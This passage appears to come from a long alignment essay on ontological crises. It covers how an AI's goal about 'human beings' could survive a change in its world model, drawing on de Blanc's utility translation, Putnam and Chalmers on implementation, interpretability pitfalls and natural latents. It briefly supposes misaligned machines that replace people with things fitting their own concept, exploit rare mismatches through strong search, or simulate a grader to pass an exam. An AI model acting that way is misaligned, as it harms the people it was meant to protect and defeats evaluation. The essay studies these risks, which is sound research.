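(The formula as printed has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, so the dimensions of the tables don't match. In the prose, de Blanc compares A₀φ with A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ with A₀.) The utility function U does not appear in this sum, so the procedure would choose the same translation, the one that best preserves predictions, whatever the agent's goal was.

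### A corridor of four squares that turns out to have five

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utilities for the four squares are (0, 0, 0, 1). Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc ran a simple search that starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements. The best map φ from ten runs was:

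| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows how the map divides one new square among the old ones. The new end squares match the old end squares, and the new middle square is about half old square 2 and half old square 3.

For the goal of standing at the right end, we multiply the old utilities by this table and get (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. This goal is easy to translate because the agent sees something at the right end that it sees nowhere else. A map that matched the right end to another square would predict the wrong observations and score worse.

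The fit is much worse in the middle. Suppose the agent stands on new square 3 and moves right. The new model predicts square 4 with certainty. To make the same prediction through the old model, we first treat the agent as equally likely to be on old square 2 or 3. The step right takes these to old squares 3 and 4. The map back sends old square 4 to new square 5, and it sends old square 3 to new square 4 with a probability of only 0.715. New square 4 therefore gets a total probability of about 36%, a penalty of about 1.5 bits. New square 5, the right end, gets about 50%, even though the agent can't reach it in one step. No pair of maps can remove all these errors, because the old model has too few squares to represent each new square separately.

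### A goal in the middle of the corridor

De Blanc tests only the goal at the right end. If the agent's goal were instead the third of the four squares, its old utilities would be (0, 0, 1, 0). The same table would turn them into (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), which spreads the goal over two squares.

If the agent can reach any square, it will go to new square 4. If it starts at the left end and has time for only two steps, it will go to new square 3 and count this as roughly half a success. It would be almost indifferent between standing on square 3 and tossing a coin to decide between square 4 and the left end, which have an average utility of 0.5. Its makers chose none of these trade-offs. The agent already knows everything about the corridor, so it can't update the figure of 0.496 by exploring further, as it might update a probability.

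In the old model, the third square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, these descriptions fit different squares. If the agent's makers chose the third square because a charging point is two steps from the left end, they would want the agent to stand on new square 3, but it prefers new square 4. The old utilities don't record why the makers chose the third square, so no method that uses only the two models and those utilities can determine which description they had in mind.

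We recognise human beings by many features that usually come together, such as having human parents, a living body and a mind. If a new theory separates some of these features, a map from the old theory to the new one that preserves predictions may give partial weight to several candidates for what "human being" means.

De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is roughly true of the four old squares, which each return to themselves at least 85% of the time. But the new middle square returns to itself only 28% of the time, less often than it ends up on either neighbour.

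Errors of this size could be more dangerous than complete failure. Pärnpuu reproduces a 2011 table in which Stuart Armstrong rated the danger of different things that might happen to a machine's utility function when its ontology changes. Armstrong saw no danger if the world became incomprehensible to the machine. He gave the highest danger rating to the case where the change adds a lot of noise to the goal, because people would have trouble detecting it.

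### What the old utilities leave open

One of Colthurst's (2013) two objections to this method is that the agent may not need to search for φ, because evidence for a new theory usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for instance, limited the range of possible speeds but also gave a rule for combining them. This seems right for nuclei and atoms, since chemists did not need a search algorithm to learn which nuclei belonged to carbon. Such evidence would help less with a model that a machine had built for itself and that nobody could read.

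Colthurst's larger objection is that composing U with φ can produce the wrong goal even when φ is correct. Suppose an agent wants to get as far as possible along a line with positions 0 to 9, so U(x) = x. It then discovers that each position contains ten smaller ones, numbered 0 to 99 in all. The composed utility is the same for positions 90 to 99, so the agent has no reason to go beyond 90. He thinks the agent would want something smoother, such as x/10. A commenter replied that φ is stochastic and could change gradually from one position to the next. φ could change that way, but the procedure picks it for how well it predicts, so nothing ensures that the utilities will be as smooth as the agent's makers would like.

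Colthurst suggests starting with a preference for certain utility functions, such as smooth or simple ones. The agent would then pick the most preferred function whose average over each group of new states equals the old utility. (His own example, x/10, is too high by 0.45 everywhere, but subtracting a constant doesn't change any choices.) He points out that someone still has to supply the preference, and that mathematics alone can't.

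Decision theorists have reached a similar result. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, study people who discover that an option they had treated as one thing comes in several versions. An arborist and a baker who plan to divide a rare orange might realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. London and Mohseni require an option's present value to equal the value the person expects it to have, on average, after drawing finer distinctions. If an option has a utility of 1 and divides into two equally likely versions, their utilities could be 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 10 and −8. The requirement even allows the average to change, as long as the person had no reason to expect a change in a particular direction.

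This principle also assumes that the new possibilities lie inside the old ones. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes Karni and Vierø's distinction between refining a set of possibilities and expanding it. Refinement divides old possibilities into smaller ones, while expansion adds possibilities outside the old set, for which the old utilities don't even supply an average. The corridor doesn't fit refinement well either, since the new middle square overlaps two of the old squares.

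### Larger models

De Blanc's procedure needs complete descriptions of both models, which must have the same actions and observations. It also works best when their structures are similar, which is more likely if accurate models tend to share categories, as the theory of natural latents suggests. He calls the method ad hoc and says that it isn't practical for large ontologies. The corridor map has 20 entries, but a map between a strip of 20 black or white squares and a strip of 21 would have about 2.2 trillion. A model of one human body has far more states than either strip. He left continuous models, time steps of different lengths and replaced sensors to future work.

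The procedure also can't help AIXI-atomic in its current form, because that agent never adopts a new model. De Blanc suggests that programmers could define a utility function for one model and translate it into a family of others before they switch the agent on. That would help if the true physics belonged to the family. But the translation would preserve any mistakes in the original definition. If the old rule counted a flask of HeLa cells as a human being, the new rule probably would too.

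In the discussion thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it was too early to look for algorithms when so many philosophical questions about ontologies were still open. Another questioned de Blanc's use of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which prediction is treated as the true one.

Researchers who study causal models have since developed similar mathematics for a different purpose. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) considers two laboratories that model the same system in different detail. One might study smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, while the other leaves out the tar. People decide which variables correspond, and an algorithm learns how their values correspond. It aims to get the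 same result whether one intervenes in the detailed model and then simplifies the result, or simplifies first and then intervenes in the coarse model. The distance it uses is symmetric, so the objection to Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't apply.

The number of possible maps still grows quickly. There are 55,980 ways to map ten values onto three so that each of the three is used, and with four such variables there are about 10¹⁹ combinations. Zennaro and colleagues avoid checking every combination by allowing stochastic maps and improving them gradually. They used the method to combine data on battery manufacturing from laboratories in France and Britain. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) considers linear maps between causal models, a step towards the continuous case. In principle, someone could compose a utility function with any of these maps,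 but the researchers aimed to relate models, not to translate goals.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) come closer to translating goals. They represent a person's ontology as a set of features, such as the number of people in a building, and the person's values as a weight for each feature. If a linear map turns the machine's features into the person's features in every possible course of events, the values carry over exactly. For example, if a machine counts adults and children separately, adding the two gives the number of people, so a value of 5 per person becomes 5 per adult and 5 per child. But if the machine counts only upright figures in clothes, no such map exists, because the same count could include any number of mannequins.

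Even when the right translation exists, human feedback may not identify the values to translate. Lang and Forré describe an evaluator who rates computer code and overlooks a security flaw in one piece. Her ratings are equally consistent with her real values and with a reward for security flaws. In this example, the ambiguity disappears if she also rates code in which she notices a flaw, provided the machine has an accurate model of what she believed about each piece.

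### Attaching the goal to a higher level

Another approach is to avoid tying the goal to the lowest level of physical description. The tutorial *ontology identification* suggests that a machine could start with a concept such as "that sparkly hard stuff" and hold a separate belief that the stuff is made of carbon atoms. After learning nuclear physics, the machine would revise its belief about what the stuff is made of, but its goal would still refer to the stuff. The tutorial reports no known formal theory of such a multi-level model. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that models at different levels don't match perfectly and may seriously contradict each other, so the machine would still have to translate between them.

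A higher-level description of human beings could mention hearts that pump blood, lungs that take in oxygen and brains that store memories. Doctors knew that hearts pump blood long before anyone discovered the atomic nucleus, and they did not have to revise that knowledge when physicists replaced atoms with fields.

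## Defining a human being by organisation instead of material

Surgeons can replace a heart valve with a mechanical one, and the heart still pumps blood. If the same is true of the rest of the body, we could define a human being by how the parts work together, whatever they are made of.

One commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* wrote that a machine's definition of "human" should be computational. A machine that discovered new physics might then find more physical processes that carry out the computation, but it should not become confused about what a human is. The commenter argued that people think about what they want at a much higher level than particular arrangements of particles, and that any physics that produced it would satisfy them.

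A computation, in this sense, is a set of states with rules for which state comes next. On this view, a person is something like a running program and the body is the machine that runs it, so new physics only adds to our knowledge of the machine.

### Multiple realisability

Multiple realisability means that different materials or mechanisms can make up the same higher-level kind of thing. In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used it to argue against the theory that pain is a particular physical state of the brain. If that theory were true, an octopus could feel pain only if its brain could be in the same physical state as ours, although its brain evolved separately and has a very different structure. Putnam thought pain was more likely to be a functional state, one that injury usually causes and that makes an animal protect itself.

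Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences in 1974. Economists have laws about money, but coins, banknotes and entries in a bank's computer have no interesting physical property in common. To restate a law about money in physical terms, we would need a long list of physical descriptions joined by "or", with no physical reason for grouping them together.

These arguments apply to "human being" only if the term is defined by function, as "money" is. If it refers to a particular kind of material, as "gold" does, then something that merely functions like a human being is an imitation.

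### Patterns that compress and predict

A physicist might object that atoms are real but patterns of atoms exist only in the mind of an observer. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed a test for whether a pattern is real. He was mainly interested in whether people really have beliefs, but he began with pictures made of dots.

Each picture has ten rows of 90 dots, which form alternating black and white bars ten dots wide. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, but the description "ten black, ten white, and so on" is much shorter. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

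The pattern can survive some errors. If nine dots are the wrong colour, it takes about 80 bits to specify how many are wrong and which ones. If 225 are wrong, it takes about 735 bits, and the full description can still be shorter than a list of every dot. If half the dots are wrong, it takes about 905 bits, so describing the picture as bars with exceptions is no shorter than listing every dot.

A real pattern also helps us predict what will happen. Dennett illustrates this with John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of squares that are either on or off. If exactly two of a square's eight neighbours are on, the square stays as it is at the next tick. If exactly three are on, the square will be on, and otherwise it will be off. A glider, which is an arrangement of five "on" squares, reappears every four ticks, one square further along a diagonal.

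Suppose we want to know where a glider will be after 400 ticks. We could update all 40,000 squares of a 200-by-200 grid 400 times, which takes 16 million steps. Or we could divide 400 by four and move the glider 100 squares. The second method is much faster, but it fails if something else on the grid gets in the way.

Dennett points out that the two methods use different ontologies. Nothing moves at the level of squares, but at the level of gliders one object crosses the grid while the squares that compose it change. He thinks beliefs and desires are real in a similar way. We can easily predict that a man will duck when someone throws a brick at him, but we could never do so by tracing every photon and every chemical signal in his nerves.

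### What the view gains

A glider survives the replacement of all its squares because its pattern persists, and a man survives the replacement of most of his atoms for much the same reason. A definition by organisation excludes the sealed drum of human ingredients and the flask of HeLa cells, because neither works as a human body does. It also explains why a tiny injury to the brainstem matters more than raising an arm, even though raising an arm moves far more material.

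The definition can also remain valid when physics moves from atoms to fields, as doctors' knowledge of the heart did. Pärnpuu calls the replacement of atomic theory by sub-atomic theory a change of granularity, meaning the model becomes more detailed but still describes the same environment.

Even AIXI-atomic might do better with such a definition. A rule that searched for fundamental atoms found nobody in the giant computer's memory, but the computer simulates people in full detail, so a rule that searched for the right computation could find them.

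The rule would still have to recognise the computation. Dennett notes that if we take a slightly noisy picture of bars, divide its dots into groups of four and write one symbol for each group, the result looks almost random to us, even though the pattern is still there. A definition by organisation therefore helps when we don't know what people ultimately consist of, but it doesn't tell us where a machine's model represents them.

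Another participant in the discussion of Armstrong's post doubted that higher-level descriptions are safe from changes in physics. Classical electromagnetism wrongly predicted that hot objects would emit infinite energy, and physicists needed quantum theory to correct it. Others replied that this is a failure of prediction. A machine whose physics leaves out general relativity might pile up so many paperclips that they collapse into a black hole, even if its definition of a paperclip is correct. In the same way, a machine with a good definition of "human being" could still harm people because its physics was wrong.

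### A clock that runs any program

To identify people by their computation, we need a way to tell which physical systems carry it out. In 1988, Putnam argued that every ordinary object carries out every computation of a simple kind, and he took this to refute the computational view of the mind. Chalmers explains the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

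Take a clock that is in a different state each minute, and a machine with two states, A and B. We can match the clock to the machine by choosing which clock states to count as A and which to count as B:

| Time | Machine that alternates | Machine that moves to B and stays there |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | A | A |
| 12:01 | B | B |
| 12:02 | A | B |
| 12:03 | B | B |
| 12:04 | A | B |
| 12:05 | B | B |
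| 12:06 | A | B |

The same clock matches both machines, and only our labels differ. Putnam's argument requires only that an object is never in exactly the same total state twice, so it doesn't need a clock. He thought this was true of every ordinary object because outside radiation and gravity keep changing it.

The machine can also have as many states as we like. If a woman's mind goes through a million states in an afternoon, we can divide a rock's afternoon into a million intervals and label each one with the matching state of her mind. If matching labels are enough to make something a human being, the rock is one during that afternoon. The philosopher John Searle made a similar argument in 1990, in which the wall behind him counted as running a word processor.

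This would be disastrous if a machine used the definition for strong search. A machine whose goal was to keep as many human beings running as possible could choose labels that make some rocks count as human beings, and ignore the people.

Chalmers replies that the labels describe only what the rock happened to do. An object implements a computation only if it would also have made the right transitions in other circumstances. If someone had moved the rock into the sun at 12:03, it would probably have entered a state that has no label. And nothing in the rock corresponds to the states the woman's mind could have entered that afternoon but didn't.

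The reply excludes the rock, but it doesn't exclude the clock, which moves reliably from each state to the next. Chalmers shows that a clock with a dial can implement any machine that takes no input. The dial stays where we set it, and each setting gives a new series of clock states to label, so we can use other settings to represent states the machine did not enter on its first run. He concludes that machines without input are a poor model of minds, because people would have acted differently if the world had been different, whereas a videotape of someone's life always plays the same way.

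For machines that take input, Putnam made the weaker claim that any object implements the machine if it gives the right outputs for its inputs. His proof fails because he considers only the inputs that the object actually receives, but Chalmers finds that a small addition to the object can fix the proof. If the object has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs, it enters a new state after every possible sequence of inputs, and we can label those states as we like.

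Suppose one machine always outputs zero, and another works out whether a number is prime and then outputs zero. The first machine also implements the second if it has a dial and a record of its inputs. Similarly, if two people would behave the same way in all circumstances, and each carries a video camera and a dial, they implement the same machines however different their brains are.

Chalmers solves this by requiring the states to have parts. An object implements a machine with 20 switches only if it has a separate region for each switch and makes the right transition from every combination of settings. Labels alone can't create regions that affect one another in the right way. A brain has billions of interacting neurons, so very few other objects would meet such a condition by accident.

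He also mentions, but doesn't answer, an argument by Tim Maudlin. Blocking a connection in a momentarily inactive part of the brain changes what the brain would do in other circumstances, and so changes which computation it implements. But it seems implausible that this would change what the person is experiencing. This is a serious problem for computational theories of consciousness. It matters less for a definition of "human being", which can reasonably depend on what someone would do in other circumstances.

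### The same problem in neural networks

Researchers who study neural networks have run into a version of Putnam's problem. To test whether a network uses a particular algorithm, they run it on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as it would under that algorithm. In effect, they check what the network would have done in other circumstances, as Chalmers requires. But a network often spreads a piece of information over many neurons, so the researchers first use an alignment map to redescribe its internal state in new variables, and then copy one of those variables.

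Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the alignment map is unrestricted. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) explains that these assumptions roughly require the network to give the right outputs, be large enough for the algorithm to fit, and lose almost no information between layers. The result is close to Putnam's claim that anything with the right outputs implements the machine.

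Sutter and colleagues also tested untrained language models, whose weights were random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With a powerful enough map, the random models passed the copying test for an algorithm that solves this task with 100% accuracy, even though they could not do the task. As training went on, simpler maps were enough. This suggests that a trained network contains some of the algorithm's structure, while for a random network the structure has to come from the map.

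A ban on complicated maps doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that has the value −1 when a sentence is about a man and +1 when it is about a woman, but has no effect on anything. The model also has an internal value that produces "is" when negative and "are" when positive. In this example, that value is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman".

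We can define a new variable halfway between these two directions, at 45 degrees to each. If we copy its value from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man, both values rise by 1. The verb value goes from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model writes "the man next to the counter are". The test wrongly suggests that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

The same paper reports that an established search method finds such false features in real language models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, even when the maps are linear. Programmers who searched a machine's model for a variable that means "human being" could be misled in the same way. They might find a variable that the machine doesn't normally use, even though altering it changes how the machine treats people.

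Chalmers's requirement of separate regions would rule out many of these maps, but it might also rule out computations that a network really performs with overlapping groups of neurons. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a more flexible test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a certain pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can work out the interpretation. The rock fails this test because a program that translated its states into a woman's would have to contain a list of her states. This seems to me the right kind of restriction for a definition, but someone must still decide how short the program has to be.

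### Which functions make a human being?

Even if we could tell which computations a system carries out, we would still have to say which of them make it a human being. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a machine that learns about paperclips in a place where everything is metal, so its definition mentions only their shape. When it finds a lake, it starts freezing water into paperclips. These have the right shape, but they melt and ruin the paper. The people who wrote the definition left out the material because every paperclip they had seen was metal.

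The same thing could happen with a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain that is detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human brain. Compare an emulation with a sleeping woman and a newborn baby under four possible definitions:

| Definition | Sleeping woman | Newborn | Emulation of an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: is talking and making plans now | no | no | yes, while active |
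| Coarse: would talk and make plans if woken | yes | no | yes |
| Fine: has the detailed brain organisation of an adult | yes | no | yes |
| Fine: has living human cells that together keep a body alive | yes | yes | no |

The definition in the second row includes the sleeping woman by counting what she would do. Chalmers uses the same idea for people who are blind, deaf and paralysed. They may receive no input from the world, but if something stimulated the visual parts of their brains, their mental states would change in the right ways. To include the newborn because she would talk and make plans after a few years of food and care, the definition would have to say how much growth and outside help it allows. Without a limit, a heap of raw materials would qualify too.

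A more detailed description doesn't necessarily help. If we copied the description from one man's brain, connection by connection, his emulation would fit it better than his newborn daughter would. We could allow more variation until the description included her, but we would need a reason to stop there. Chalmers's reply to Putnam makes it harder to decide how much detail to require, because it relies on detailed structure to exclude rocks and clocks, and a description with enough detail can also exclude other people.

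A rule that defines a human being by the simplest machine that still produces the right behaviour, ignoring any further detail, might count a giant table listing a response to every possible series of inputs as a person. Chalmers shows that for machines whose states have no parts, this rule makes behaviour the only criterion, because any two such machines that behave alike also implement a common simpler machine that behaves the same way.

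Dennett doesn't think there is always one right level of detail. A simple pattern with many errors can be more useful than a complicated pattern with few, depending on how dangerous the errors are and how much calculation we can do. A bird that eats insects tracks them one at a time, but an anteater can treat the ants in a patch of ground as a single quantity.

Dennett also argues that two equally real patterns can disagree about important cases. Suppose two people have different theories of what a woman, Ella, believes and wants, and both usually predict her behaviour well. One person predicts that she will kill herself and the other does not. Whatever she does, the person who was wrong can treat the failed prediction as one of the errors that every such theory makes, and over the long run neither theory may do better. In his view, there may be no deeper fact about which theory describes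 her real beliefs.

"Living human body" and "human mind" could both be real patterns by Dennett's test. Each allows short descriptions and useful predictions. The two nearly always occur together, but an emulation might have a human mind without a living human body. Even if both patterns are real, the test doesn't determine which one "human being" refers to, so people would have to decide how much weight to give each.

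### Does the material matter to consciousness?

Some philosophers think an emulation could behave exactly like a person and feel nothing. Searle argued that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet, and that a simulation of a brain need not produce consciousness, because he thought consciousness depends on the causal powers of the brain's biology. Under integrated information theory, a computer could also run an emulation without being conscious, because the theory's measure of consciousness depends on the physical causes inside the computer and not on the program.

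A common reply is that some simulations do produce the real thing, as when a simulated calculator adds numbers. The disagreement is then about whether consciousness is more like addition or more like wetness, which a simulated rainstorm does not produce.

Defenders of the computational view also imagine surgeons who replace a woman's neurons one by one with electronic parts that respond to signals in the same way. She would keep talking and acting as before, and it seems odd to suppose that her experience would fade without her noticing. But with these parts she would say she feels the same whether or not she does, so neither her reports nor any other test of her behaviour could show whether her experience had faded.

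The answer matters for a machine that protects human beings. If emulations feel nothing and the definition includes them, the machine might replace living people with emulations and count everyone as safe. It might also delete conscious emulations to free up computer memory if the definition requires living cells. Its makers could guard against the first mistake by forbidding the machine to treat an emulation as a substitute for a living person, but they would still have to decide whether it may switch an emulation off.

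## Relying on categories that any accurate model would contain

A definition by organisation still needs someone to choose which functions count and how much detail to require. Some AI researchers hope that the structure of the world determines most of these choices. On the natural abstraction view, any efficient learner, whether a brain or a computer, will find certain summaries of the world. If "human being" is one of them, a capable machine will have its own counterpart to our concept even if nobody defines it, and that counterpart should survive a change in the machine's theory of physics.

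Temperature is one such summary. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, but a thermometer gives nearly the same reading anywhere in a sealed box of still air. Anyone who uses one corner of the gas to predict the opposite corner needs the temperature. Once they know it, also knowing the exact motions of the molecules in the first corner barely improves the prediction.

People seem to share many summaries of this kind. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn a new word from a few examples. If each example answers one yes-or-no question, five examples can pick out one concept from at most 32. Even a strip of 20 black or white squares allows 2^1,048,576 concepts, if every set of possible patterns counts as a concept. A baby must therefore have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word. The paper also cites signs that neural networks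 develop many of the same concepts as people, and it looks for conditions that would guarantee such agreement.

### Two observers of a bent coin

Suppose Alice and Bob watch someone flip a bent coin 1,000 times, and they give the same probability to every possible series of results. Alice explains the flips by the coin's bias, which is how often it lands heads in the long run. The bias is a latent variable, a quantity that Alice infers but doesn't observe. Bob predicts the flips with a large neural network whose internal numbers Alice can't interpret. She wants to be sure, without looking inside Bob's model, that it contains the bias too. Matching predictions don't guarantee this because, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued, two models can make identical predictions and have completely different internal structures.

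Wentworth and Lorell put two conditions on a latent variable, Λ (lambda). We can call the first 500 flips X₁ and the last 500 X₂.

*Mediation* means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ given Λ) = P(X₁ given Λ) × P(X₂ given Λ).

If Alice starts out thinking that every bias of the coin is equally likely, she thinks any number of heads from 0 to 500 is equally likely in the second half of the flips. After seeing 350 heads in the first half, she expects roughly 320 to 380 in the second. But if she already knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, she expects about 350 heads in the second half whatever happened in the first.

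*Redundancy* means that X₁ and X₂ are each enough on their own to work out Λ. A coin with a bias of 70% usually gives between 330 and 370 heads in 500 flips, so either half of a set of 1,000 flips is enough to estimate the bias to within about four percentage points.

A natural latent is a latent variable that meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's variables, whatever they are, satisfy mediation, so that his model fully explains the connection between the two halves. They prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of Bob's variables, so anyone who knew the values of his variables could calculate the value of hers.

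In the simplest case, Alice only cares whether the coin favours heads or tails. Suppose each were 50% likely given Bob's variables. By mediation, the two halves of the series of flips are independent once we know his variables, so they would point to opposite sides half the time. But if the coin is badly bent, the two halves almost always point to the same side. Bob's variables must therefore determine which side the coin favours.

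*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes how a researcher could apply this result to a neural network that predicts the rolls of a biased die. If she finds some activity in the network that makes the first 100 rolls independent of the next 100, that activity must encode the die's bias, perhaps along with other things. If she can estimate some activity from either batch of rolls alone, the bias must determine that activity, though the activity might encode only part of the bias, such as how often the die lands on 1 or 2. Activity that meets both conditions carries the same information as the bias, because each determines the other.

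### How much error the theorem allows

Nobody can recover a coin's exact bias from 500 flips, so redundancy holds only approximately here. We can measure the error by entropy, the average amount of uncertainty in bits. A person has one bit of uncertainty about a fair coin flip before seeing the result and none afterward.

Alice can make her variable easier to recover by rounding it, for example by recording only which of ten equal ranges contains the bias. Either half of the flips then leaves her with about 0.4 bits of uncertainty about the range. But the rounded variable no longer mediates perfectly. The two halves share about 3.4 bits of information, and they still share about 0.6 bits when she knows the range, because the first half is still evidence of whether the bias is near the top or the bottom of that range. Wider ranges would reduce the redundancy error and increase the mediation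 error.

The theorem allows for errors of both kinds. If Bob's variables have a mediation error of ε₁ bits, and either half leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then his variables leave at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about hers. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a woman flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The coin's bias mediates exactly, so ε₁ is zero and the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

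Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker conditions give the same guarantee. Bob may use any variable that mediates, including a record of the first 500 flips. This record mediates because, once the whole first half is known, it gives no further information about the second. Alice's variable is a function of this record only if the first half alone determines it. Bob could instead memorise the second half, so the second half alone must also determine Alice's variable. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. Alice needs both if she knows only that Bob's variables mediate. If she also knew that his network was too small to memorise 500 flips, weaker conditions might be enough.

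If Bob does memorise the flips, the guarantee is true but not very useful. His record approximately determines the bias, but nothing in his model represents the bias until someone counts the heads. The theorem doesn't limit how complicated it can be to calculate Alice's variables from his. Sutter and colleagues found that researchers can identify almost any algorithm in almost any network if they allow complicated enough maps between the two. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

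### From a coin to a person

To apply the theorem to "human being", we need at least two parts of the world from which we can learn the same thing. We could divide a sample of 1,000 people into two groups of 500. Alice could learn the normal body temperature, the usual number of bones and how a heart works from either group. Once she knew these general facts, studying the people in one group would teach her little about those in the other. The general facts are therefore rather like the bias of the coin. But someone had to choose the 1,000 people, and the general facts don't determine whether a whole-brain emulation should have been among them.

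We could instead ask whether a single room contains a person. Suppose a camera records a face and a microphone records a voice. Redundancy nearly holds, because either recording is ordinarily enough to show that someone is there. But mediation fails, because the face and the voice both also reveal the person's age and sex. Alice could add age, sex, health and mood to her variable, until she could learn nothing more about the voice from the face. By then her variable would contain much more than "there is a human being in the room", and she might not be able to infer all of it from the voice alone.

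Redundancy also fails in the unusual cases where we most need help. A mannequin has a face but no voice, and an emulation could have a voice but no living body. If the face and the voice suggest different answers, neither alone can determine which is right.

The coin example has a proof and measured errors, but the extension to "human being" is only a sketch. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* acknowledges this gap and predicts that most everyday concepts, such as cars and trees, will turn out to be more complicated structures, with several latent variables and different conditions on each. At the time, its authors were still trying to work out the mathematics for a simple model of clusters.

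### When the predictions agree only on familiar cases

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probability to every possible combination of X₁ and X₂. They can disagree about the rest of the world, so Bob may know nuclear physics that Alice has never heard of. But they must agree about X₁ and X₂ even in cases neither has seen, while programmers can compare a machine's predictions with ours only on data that someone has collected.

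Suppose X₁ is a photograph of something and X₂ is whether it answers when someone speaks to it. In all the data so far, people in clothes answer and nothing else does. Alice uses the variable "human being" and Bob uses "upright figure in clothes". Both variables are natural latents for these data and always have the same value, so each is a function of the other, as the theorem requires. Then a shop puts mannequins outside its door. From a photograph of one, Alice expects silence and Bob expects an answer. The theorem no longer applies because their predictions differ, and they could not have foreseen this from the earlier data.

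Even if the data had included a few mannequins, the tolerance for error could have hidden them. If two yes-or-no variables differ in one case in a million, each leaves at most about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the other. An error of 0.12 bits, as in the coin example, allows them to differ in one case in 60. Because the theorem averages errors over the cases the agents expect to meet, it offers little protection against strong search, in which a machine looks for the rare cases where its concept and ours differ.

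### A machine that models the world in quantum fields

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) writes that he thinks natural abstraction probably holds, but he gives about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right and advanced AI systems will use concepts quite unlike ours. In that case, a machine with the goal of keeping humans around would apply its own concept of "humans". It would replace us with things that fit this concept and use fewer resources, even if we would not call them human.

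In the comments on Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky gave a more moderate view. He would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of an electron in a machine, because electrons are part of the world the machine has to predict. He expects a machine's concepts to differ more from ours when they relate to action, and most when they are what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker works. For instance, a machine that never experiences effort might have no concept of "easy to understand".

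One participant offered "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as examples of concepts that are not reflective. Another objected that people disagree about whether a couple is married because they weigh law, religion and tradition differently. Counting the human beings in a lift is like counting apples, but deciding whether an emulation is a human being may be more like deciding whether a couple is married.

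One commenter doubted that a machine could talk and reason about people without understanding their ontology. Wentworth replied with the extreme case of a machine that models the whole world directly in terms of quantum fields. Some of the field patterns it simulates are people, but it never uses the concept "human being" in its own reasoning, so its model need not contain anything that represents that concept. To give the machine an instruction about human beings, we would have to specify them fully in terms of fields.

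Natural latents don't solve this problem. If everything about people supervenes on physics, the state of the fields already determines whether there is a person in the room, so the theorem adds nothing on that point. For a two-way match, the machine would also need a variable it could recover from either of two parts of the world. The complete state of the fields doesn't qualify, because the fields in one corner of the room don't determine those in another.

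Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect real machines to be different. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between two parts of the world, so a system that can pass only limited information from its observations to its predictions will often do best to represent it. The quantum-field machine has no such limit, but no real machine could work this way. Even a classical description of one man takes about 4 × 10²⁸ numbers, and storing them at one number per atom would take about as many atoms as there are in six men. A real machine would have to summarise, much as someone who can't update every square in the Game of Life has to think about gliders. The example therefore shows that accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee human concepts, though efficient prediction may still make them likely.

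### Would training force the machine to learn our concepts?

The commenter objected to the quantum-field machine example that physicists can still solve school mechanics problems without relativity, so the machine could presumably adopt our ontology whenever someone asked it a question. Wentworth, who said he was playing devil's advocate, replied that it wouldn't need to, because it could simulate the effects of every sound its loudspeaker might make and choose the one with the best result. To pass an exam, it could simulate the grader.

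The commenter asked why this would matter if the machine's answers were just as good. Wentworth replied that they would be good according to the machine's representation of the goal. If we told the machine to improve a company in a way we would accept after long thought, the result would depend on what it counted as "the company" and "accepting".

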